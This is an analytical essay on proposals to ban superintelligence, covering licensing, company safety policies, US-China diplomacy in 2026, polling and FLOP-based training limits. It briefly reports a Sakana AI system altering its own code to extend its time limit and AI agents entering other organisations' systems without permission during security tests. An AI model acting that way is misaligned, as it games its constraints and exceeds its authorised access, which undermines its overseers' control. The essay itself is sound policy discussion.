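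A government could instead refuse every licence until a developer proved its system safe. If nobody can supply the proof, this amounts to a ban, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that officials would keep refusing. Their argument in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* is against an international research institute, although it applies equally to a licensing office. The staff might have to reject thousands of proposals over several decades while enthusiastic scientists promised them a cure for cancer. The people in charge of the Chernobyl safety test and the launch of the space shuttle Challenger found another postponement too embarrassing. The Chernobyl operators had already failed to complete their test three times and expected to lose their jobs if they put it off again. NASA launched Challenger after three delays in quick succession.

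Two famous disasters are a small and unrepresentative sample, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know less about institutions than about AI. Drug regulators, for example, turn down applications every year. The agency in the draft treaty could face the same pressure to say yes, although a developer would first have to get past a general prohibition. The agency would review training runs below the prohibited size, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days or ask for more time. The treaty's council could also allow larger runs by a two-thirds vote, for purposes such as medical technology.

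### Company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies have written policies that set out which safeguards each level of dangerous capability requires. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. According to Barnett and Thiergart, all of them rely on a gap between warning signs and danger, although only Google DeepMind's policy and the first version of Anthropic's discuss it explicitly. The policies therefore have all the weaknesses of the tests they depend on. They also require a company to keep its promise when doing so is expensive.

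Yudkowsky and Soares expect competition to defeat such promises. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"* they argue that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. If OpenAI closed anyway, a rival would carry on. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He adds that a company's collapse would not free up much hardware, because other developers would buy the chips. He does see moral differences between the companies. In remarks to the New York Times, quoted by The Decoder, he called some of Anthropic's employees "noticeably better than the pack", but he still wants the law to treat every company alike.

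A change to Anthropic's safety policy tested this argument in February 2026. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic kept its framework and added regular risk reports, but it weakened the clause that would have constrained it most. It did so because of competition, as Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted.

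This is good evidence against voluntary promises but weaker evidence against regulation, because a rule that bound every company equally would remove the fear of falling behind, at least within one country.

### Audits and liability

An outside auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, protected its weights and reported its accidents. This is useful because the public otherwise has only the company's word. To prevent extinction, however, the auditor would need a standard that separates safe systems from unsafe ones, so the objection to licences applies here too.

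Critics of the book's outlook are more hopeful about testing. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that auditing methods will get much better at finding faults, but concedes that they are "not there yet". It discusses a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help in predicting the illness, and testing had not caught the mistake. Testing also failed to catch the early misbehaviour of Microsoft's Sydney chatbot. The sepsis example may make faults look too easy to fix, because once someone noticed this one, an engineer could describe it in a sentence and remove the signal. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone can yet do the same for a large language model.

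Liability encourages companies to take more care by making them pay for the harm they cause. No court would be left to award damages for human extinction, and even after a smaller catastrophe a company cannot lose more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit is also unlikely to stop developers who build superintelligence despite believing it might kill them and their families. Yudkowsky sorts dangerous products by whom they can hurt. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would by default leave the matter to them and the company. He would let cities and countries make their own rules about something like cigarette smoke. He thinks products that can kill people on the other side of the planet, including superintelligence, call for treaties.

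### Rules that stop at a border

The people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres in the United States asked Yudkowsky for his opinion. The ban would have lasted until the country had sensible AI regulations. He answered that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added a clause to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar rules.

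Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the United States and China both paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching today's best systems, since nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

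Some supporters of a worldwide prohibition also favour national ones. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, agrees that a plan cannot work if it leaves adversaries free to build superintelligence. But ControlAI thinks each country should still prohibit it on its own territory, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. The group objects only to domestic bans on things with many other uses, such as data centres, and regards those bans as unilateral disarmament. On the book's premises, a country loses nothing of value by prohibiting superintelligence, since it would kill whoever built it.

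### Waiting for a smaller disaster

Some people who accept the danger expect a lesser AI disaster to frighten governments into acting in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is possible, but that the wrong reaction is more likely. An AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people a chance to respond, so the warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. People could then blame something other than the race to superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might blame the user and say they must hurry to build an AI that defends against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

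Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to small alarms. *The Lemoine Effect* names this tendency after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises an issue too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the issue is real, they have learned to ignore it. One example in the supplement is a Sakana AI system that tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. People used to say that such events would make the world take notice, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe the actual response as "a collective shrug".

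Yudkowsky and Soares use the COVID pandemic as their historical example. Some biologists had long warned about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and many experts thought a laboratory accident might have started the pandemic. They argue that even this possibility should have been enough to end such research, but in August 2025 it was continuing largely without restriction worldwide. The comparison with AI is less close than it looks, because scientists still dispute where the virus came from, while a company that finds its own AI breaking into a computer system can usually tell what was responsible.

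Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA could learn from the Apollo 1 fire because its spacecraft design was already close to working, whereas AI developers would not know what to repair after a disaster. The fire killed the mission's three astronauts in 1967, and NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded.

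People can also use a shock to pursue a goal they already had. Members of the US government who wanted to overthrow Iraq's rulers used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to bring that about, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians might use an AI accident in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if enough of them already wanted a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason to prepare now, whether or not a warning ever comes.

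### Warnings and responses in 2026

The supplement's claims about warnings date from 2025, and events in 2026 tested them. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) had got into other organisations' real systems without permission during security tests. In response, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and held back its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI disclosed more incidents and paused training and other work with its most capable models until it had further safeguards.

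Public attention also changed when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Fortune (2026) suggested that his might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. Lichtenberg points out that others had said much the same before. The Lemoine effect predicts that a familiar alarm will lose its force, but this one gained some. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in the supplement, where they wrote that it might not even take a disaster to change people's minds.

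Governments have also taken limited steps. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines and, as a last resort, orders to withdraw a model from the European market. This gives it little power over a company that builds a system outside the EU and keeps it for internal use. Illinois adopted a law on AI audits. In late September six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

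Supporters of gradual regulation can fairly claim that the system worked better than the book predicted. Within months of the first incidents, companies had paused training and outside auditors had a larger role. But the companies decided when each pause would end. OpenAI had only just resumed work in late August when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and further incidents followed. Most official responses aim to build powerful AI under better supervision, which is close to the wrong lesson Yudkowsky and Soares feared people would draw. Whether it is wrong depends on whether alignment can succeed in time.

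### Smaller first steps

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, lists among the book's premises that all existing plans to prevent extinction "are clearly doomed". The objections to the measures in this section are not equally strong. Binding rules could overcome competitive pressure, and an international agreement could overcome the problem of borders, without a ban on all progress. But however strong their legal powers, regulators would still not know where the threshold is or what a safe superintelligence looks like. The case for a ban over strict regulation therefore rests mainly on these two gaps in knowledge, and it weakens if researchers can narrow either of them.

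Partial rules might also prepare the way for a ban. A government that wants to stop large training runs will need officials who understand them, a legal right to enter data centres, and companies that are used to reporting what they do. Audit laws and the European powers help to create these. Criticism can also make a national measure more international, as it did in a small way when the data-centre proposal gained an export clause. But politicians may treat a weak rule as a solution and lose interest in a stronger one.

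In a footnote to the draft treaty, Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that states may prefer smaller steps that let AI research continue for now but keep open the option of shutting it down. They advise against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and are not confident that it will become much clearer before it is too late, but they note that MIRI's Technical Governance Team is working on proposals for governments that choose this course. Scher and colleagues include a staged version of their own agreement.

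## Getting governments to agree to a worldwide ban

The case for a worldwide ban depends partly on how little time a narrower ban would gain. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and a joint pause with China a couple of years.

They cite 2025 data from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores AI models on a common index. In September 2026 the index still showed an American lead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which it presented as the best model with downloadable weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). This roughly 12-point gap does not convert directly into months, and the comparison leaves out Chinese models with private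 weights, so it neither confirms nor refutes the six-month estimate.

The gap in hardware may be wider. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to stress the lag. Chinese companies have been able to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, which would help them catch up despite weaker chips at home.

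The exact figure matters little to Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that a few years would be enough to solve alignment. It matters more to someone who thinks two more years of research could help substantially, because a pause by the United States and China alone might then be worthwhile. The estimates may also be too short, because followers learn from the leaders' products and published research and might slow down with nobody ahead of them.

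A worldwide agreement would also remove a common excuse for racing. Scher and colleagues describe the developers who fear catastrophe as stuck in a collective action problem, and note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would go on without him. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country and suppress dangerous work in the rest.

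### Who would decide

The draft treaty and the MIRI report would give control to very different bodies.

| | Draft treaty | MIRI report |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Fifteen members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France permanently, and ten others elected for two-year terms | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Decisions | Majority vote, or two-thirds for some matters, with no vetoes | Consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical staff |
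| Other parties | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and elects the ten | May recommend changes, and may join debates if the council invites them |
| Budget | All parties pay, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members pay |

The draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows the usual pattern of international organisations and gives countries a say in the rules they must obey. But the ten elected members of its council make up exactly two-thirds of the votes, so together they could appoint the agency's head over the objections of all five permanent members. The United States and China would have to give up the most under a ban, and it is hard to imagine either accepting a system in which other countries could outvote it on the limits.

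Scher and colleagues would give each of the two governments a veto, so that neither could loosen the limits alone under pressure from its own companies. The veto also makes the limits harder to tighten. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a training limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it. Since better algorithms make any fixed limit more permissive over time, a deadlock would in effect loosen the limits.

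Other countries would have reason to object to the two-country council, because American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every medium-sized training run, wherever it took place, and the council could amend the agreement without the other parties' votes. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if it suits their interests, and they leave any further seats to negotiation. A council of two still seems the more realistic way to begin, because no ban can work without the United States and China. It would probably have to add members before countries such as Russia, India or France accepted its authority.

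Taiwan is a problem for either design because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it declares itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

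### Why a country might join

Under both texts, only member countries could own or run AI chip factories, or chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members could keep using existing models and train small new ones, and the overseers could exempt larger projects in fields such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues add security benefits and access to shared AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions if these incentives are not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would go as far as military force against a government determined to press ahead.

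Access to chips should matter most to countries that import them. It is a weaker incentive for China, which is building up its own supply. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence. China would mainly gain assurance that the United States had stopped too. The United States would gain the same assurance about China, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also give up its technological lead.

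Yudkowsky and Soares mainly hope that governments will agree to a ban out of self-preservation. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies, because its leaders understand that nobody wins a nuclear war. The example shows that even a reckless government avoids suicide. However, a nuclear weapon is useful to its owner without being fired, and its effects are well known. If the book is right, merely creating superintelligence is fatal, so leaders would have to believe in the danger before anyone could demonstrate it.

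Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some government might take the risk if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they say the real odds are nothing like this. However, the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues use to justify their agreement is much closer to that gamble than to certain death. A leader who accepted only the 10% figure might still want to race, especially if he expected a rival to do so. Their MIRI report therefore has to rely more than the book does on inspections, rewards and penalties.

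Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a coalition could restrain a leader who remained unconvinced. If the governments of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all believed that their survival depended on preventing superintelligence, and said so clearly, even a sceptic would probably not want to defy them. This is plausible for a small or medium-sized country, but it does not help persuade the United States and China, whose agreement the coalition needs.

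### The missing political will and the staged plan

The strongest practical objection is that neither the United States nor China wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede this in their abstract, writing that in mid-2025 neither country was worried enough to halt AI development. They think this would change if leaders understood the risk, and they want a draft agreement ready if that happens. They also expect support from people who care more about mass unemployment, misuse of AI or international instability than about misalignment. Yudkowsky and Soares also leave open whether leaders will come to believe the argument.

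An appendix to the MIRI report sketches how governments could start with cheaper measures and build up to a ban. Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical path and do not recommend it as the best one. It has six stages:

1. **Transparency.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments start tracking chips and research, declare some of what they find, and fund work on verification. The declaration would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that limits AI control over nuclear weapons.
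2. **Communication.** Officials set up secure channels between the two capitals. Each year the governments confidentially tell each other what their most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware runs them, and where their data centres are. They also give notice before starting very large training runs. Other countries begin to make similar declarations voluntarily.
3. **Commitments.** The United States and China lead negotiations on training limits, the consolidation of chips and restrictions on research. They test methods of checking what chips are doing before anyone has to depend on them.
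4. **The full agreement.** The ban takes effect.
5. **Preparation.** Countries use the time to work on alignment, and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. **Superintelligence.** Countries build it with the solutions they have found, and keep their safeguards in place.

The early stages are useful even if the later ones never happen, because a government that knows what its rival is doing is less likely to mistake a new model for preparation for an attack. They would also provide information needed for a later ban. For instance, if governments exchanged data-centre locations, inspectors would have a starting list.

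Scher and colleagues give no dates for the stages, and the plan's weak point is how long it could take. According to the draft treaty's notes, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated intermittently for nine years before signing the START nuclear treaty in 1991. At the same pace, talks that began in 2026 would finish in 2035. The forecasters whom Scher and colleagues cite give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, which is one of the developments the ban is meant to prevent. The stages could lead to a ban in time only if governments moved much faster than they did on nuclear weapons, or if AI progress slowed for other reasons.

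### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China have taken some early steps. On 25 September 2026, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The name is misleading for readers of the book, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in a statement the next day, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments said the purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits.

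Trump has rejected slowing down, saying that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Two days before the announcement, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on AI, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (September 2026). Their audience included the five governments that would hold permanent seats on the draft treaty's council, though the briefing doesn't commit any of them to act.

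The governments had promised another exchange by November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release at it, and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

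It is less clear whether they agreed on anything else. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no details. It adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent's account, as AsiaOne published it, does not mention such guardrails by name. The Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

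These results fall within the first two of Scher and colleagues' six stages. The military agreement resembles the declaration on banned uses, and the incident channel is one of the secure links they propose. Bessent reported no promise about cyberattacks, no exchange of data-centre locations and no advance notice of large training runs. Both governments talk about managing the risks of AI while they compete to build it, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

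Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Such controls could help a later ban, because Scher and colleagues want advanced chips to stay in a small group of countries. But the controls are now meant to keep China behind, which gives Beijing a reason to suspect that an American proposal for limits has the same aim. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

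### What Americans say they want

American public opinion is more favourable to a ban than American policy is. In a survey shortly before the November congressional elections, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported that in September 68% of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

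Other pollsters found worry about AI, but less support for stopping it. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, as Bull reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In a Politico survey, 48% supported a pause on more advanced models and 31% supported continuing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 63% in that headline includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. Only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

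A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September gives the best idea of how these views fit together. CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that most Americans feared AI models might harm people by acting on their own, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China.

This last view would make an American pause hard to defend at home if China carried on. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal avoids two of the most common reasons for opposing a halt, because it would bind China as well and leave existing AI in use. But voters who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may still oppose foreign inspectors in American data centres or the loss of the American lead. These polls also cover only the United States, while a ban most needs the consent of both the United States and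 China.

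## Deciding how much AI training to prohibit

A government that joined the ban would have to tell its companies exactly which training runs are illegal. The draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the limits in FLOP:

- Anyone may carry out a training run of less than 10²² FLOP without reporting it.
- Governments must report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, and the treaty's agency can refuse it.
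- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal.
- For post-training, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP, ten times lower.

The council can make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, either allowing a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision or making approval the default for a class of smaller runs.

To get approval, a government submits the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. The staff may ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The agency's 30-day review is slow for the smallest runs in this range, which sixteen H100s can finish in about a week. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, with American and Chinese inspectors, that allows developers to use only techniques on an approved list.

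The post-training limit is aimed mainly at models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have published weights, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could stop large modifications. The limits would have covered DeepSeek's V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), its R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and judging by the difference between these rounded estimates, the extra training alone would probably have exceeded the post-training limit.

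The agency's staff can propose new limits at any time. If the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides, which could be as few as six votes if only the minimum of ten members attend. By contrast, a single country can block an amendment to the treaty itself. The head of the agency has the same thirty-day emergency power as in the MIRI report.

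The agency may test models trained within the limits to judge whether the limits are still right. This is a better use of tests than trying to prove a frontier model safe, because if small models performed unexpectedly well, the agency would know the limits had become too loose.

### How long it takes to reach the limits

Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they reach 10²² FLOP after about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The same calculation for larger numbers of chips gives these times:

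| H100s at full speed | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

In practice, chips rarely run at full speed. Scher and colleagues assume half speed, but with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their figures for sixteen H100s are therefore the same, 7.3 days and two years. At half speed with 16-bit numbers, every time in the table would double.

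The limit on unmonitored chips is meant to work together with the limits on training. An owner of sixteen H100s, which the treaty lets people keep outside monitored sites, could secretly pass the reporting threshold in a week, but would need two years for a run large enough to be banned outright, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". The chip limit is a weaker safeguard against post-training, because the same owner could download a powerful model with published weights and pass the 10²³ limit in 73 days.

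The limits also apply to each run separately, and the training article has no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer might therefore divide a long post-training run into pieces of just under 10²² FLOP and report none of them. The chip limit restricts this, since sixteen H100s can perform at most about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, but that is still five times the post-training limit.

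Ten owners could also pool their chips and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days with 160 H100s. The treaty treats chips that work on a task together as one cluster, even if they are in different places, so this would be illegal, but the authorities would have to notice it. The treaty also forbids owners to rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

The other end of the table matters for breakout time, which is how long a country that abandons the ban would need to reach a dangerous result. With 100,000 H100s, a country could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in under three hours, long before the council's 24 hours for seeking consensus ran out. But it would not have a superintelligence then, because the drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. Nobody knows where that level is. If it were 10²⁶ FLOP, the same chips would need about twelve days at full speed, and if it were 10²⁷,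 about four months. Failed attempts would add time, while starting from the weights of a strong existing model might save some.

A country's breakout time therefore depends mostly on how many chips it could seize or switch back on, and much less on the training limit it had previously obeyed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their plan. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others far longer to intervene. Their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong monitoring and willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough. But other governments would have to act within days or weeks, faster than economic sanctions usually work.

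### Eight chips or sixteen

In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that monitoring might begin when someone owns more than eight of 2024's most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI work. They present eight as a clearly safe number. The draft treaty allows twice as much, sixteen H100-equivalents, which a footnote describes as "likely still safe for some time yet".

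Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many, so Scher and colleagues think the limit would have little effect on hobbyists. They also think small training runs on such hardware probably pose minimal risk if governments restrict AI research too. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight H100s. An unmonitored owner would then need twice as long to reach the training limits, about five months for the post-training limit and four years for 10²⁴ FLOP. However, inspectors would have to find more clusters, including smaller ones, and Scher and colleagues expect clusters to become difficult to find below about a hundred chips.

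The treaty also limits computing speed, while the book limits the number of chips. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are just within the treaty's limit, but three in the same building exceed it. A limit on the number of chips would become looser as manufacturers made faster ones.

Some critics focused on the lower figure. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, lists a ban on owning more than eight state-of-the-art GPUs without oversight among the book's demands. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but they mean the most advanced data-centre chips, while many readers know GPUs as the graphics cards in gaming computers.

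Readers then argued online about whether the rule would reach home computers. The supplement had stated that H100s were typically tens to thousands of times better at AI work than standard computers. That figure came from a comparison with CPUs, the general-purpose processors in those computers. Critics objected that this exaggerated the gap, because most of a home computer's computing power is in its graphics chip (GPU). Someone who had helped write the passage accepted that comparing H100s with consumer GPUs might make more sense. MIRI updated the text and added a footnote showing where the claim came from.

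The same contributor conceded that desktop GPUs sold for AI work are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips, and expected the treaty to classify them as AI chips. The contributor still thought ordinary computers mattered to how burdensome a treaty would be, because governments could tolerate a ban on the best consumer GPUs but could hardly ban laptops.

If a desktop GPU has a third of an H100's computing power, an owner would need more than 48 of them, linked or in one place, to exceed the treaty's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents. Someone with a single gaming computer would not have to declare it. The worry about consumer hardware is more reasonable over the long term, because better algorithms could eventually make that hardware dangerous. This is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well.

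Bensinger of MIRI read MacAskill's review as opposing government monitoring of computing power. MacAskill replied that he had worded the sentence poorly and definitely did not hold that view, since he wants society to have more options. He objects to the worldwide halt, which he considers extremely unlikely and possibly harmful if governments implement it badly. For example, he thinks stopping the leading developers would let others catch up, leaving more competitors in the race if it resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

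A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have some of this effect, since weaker developers could still train up to the limit while the leaders could go no further. But everyone would have to stop at the same limit, so the damage would come mainly if the ban ended or collapsed too early.

### Whether computing power is the right measure

Scher and colleagues would rather regulate what an AI can do than how much computation went into it. They treat computation, measured in FLOP, as the available substitute because a developer can estimate it before training but cannot estimate the system's abilities. They cite research on the limitations of compute thresholds but do not discuss them fully.

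FLOP are a rough measure of danger, because a large run may produce a harmless specialised scientific model, while a smaller run may produce a capable general system. The exceptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles are meant to help with harmless large runs. Scher and colleagues also admit that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include obviously safe software such as spellcheckers. Most such programs presumably need too little training to reach even the reporting threshold, so the exceptions matter more for large specialised models.

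Developers can also improve a model considerably with post-training that uses much less computation than the original run. The separate limit on post-training partly answers this objection, but the drafters give no calculation to justify setting it at a tenth of the main limit. The limit is also the same whatever model the developer starts from, although a small amount of post-training on a very powerful model could be riskier than a full training run on a weak one.

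Improvements after training are harder to restrict. OpenAI's o-series models produce better answers by computing for longer before they reply, and a training limit does not count that computation. The treaty's restrictions on methods also do not cover techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompting or the better supporting software that produced the gains in the Naptime experiments. The ban would leave many strong models in use, and people could keep finding better ways to run them.

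Scher and colleagues call the o-series an early sign that progress may come to depend less on training. They think their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could worsen if governments delayed. The ban's start date therefore matters more than the 10²⁴ figure. A ban that started in 2025 would have left that year's models in service, and a later one will leave stronger models in service, whatever limit it sets on new training.

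### Why the limit is so low

Scher and colleagues suggest a limit below the size of the largest existing training runs because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would have far worse consequences than setting it too low. Governments could raise a limit that turned out to be too low, and the loss would be the useful models that developers could have built in the meantime. A limit that was too high might lead to human extinction before governments could lower it.

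They also want a margin to allow for better algorithms, but the one they chose is thin. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match R1 about fifteen months after its release in January 2025, so the margin below R1 may already be gone. R1 did not threaten humanity, so losing that margin doesn't make the limit dangerous, but governments would have to keep lowering the limit unless they also stopped research on algorithms.

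The lower threshold is around 10²² FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared innocuous, and hobbyists are unlikely to pass that level by accident. For training runs between the two limits, the reports and tests are meant to keep the agency informed about progress that happens despite the ban.

Countries have agreed on numerical limits like these before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues point out that such numbers prevent disputes over vaguer language. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the naval powers accepted limits below their existing strength and had to scrap dozens of large warships. Warships and bombs were easier cases than AI training, because the negotiators knew what those weapons could do.

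None of the 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP had caused a catastrophe, which is evidence that the limit was safe by the standards of 2025. A critic could use the same evidence to argue that the limit is too low and propose 10²⁵ instead. The authors cannot show that a run of that size would be dangerous. Their argument depends on how much worse it would be to set the limit too high than too low, so it is stronger for readers who think the danger is close than for those who expect it only at far larger scales.

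## Finding AI chips and moving them to monitored sites

A government can enforce a limit on training only if it knows where the chips are. The draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives each party 120 days from the treaty's start to find every covered chip cluster (more than 16 H100-equivalents) on its territory and put it under monitoring at a site the party has declared to the agency.

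### Registering and moving the chips

Within the same 120 days, each government must send the agency a register of its clusters. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, any serial numbers, and the connections between the chips. The connections matter because training needs much faster ones than inference. Governments must update the register at least every 90 days.

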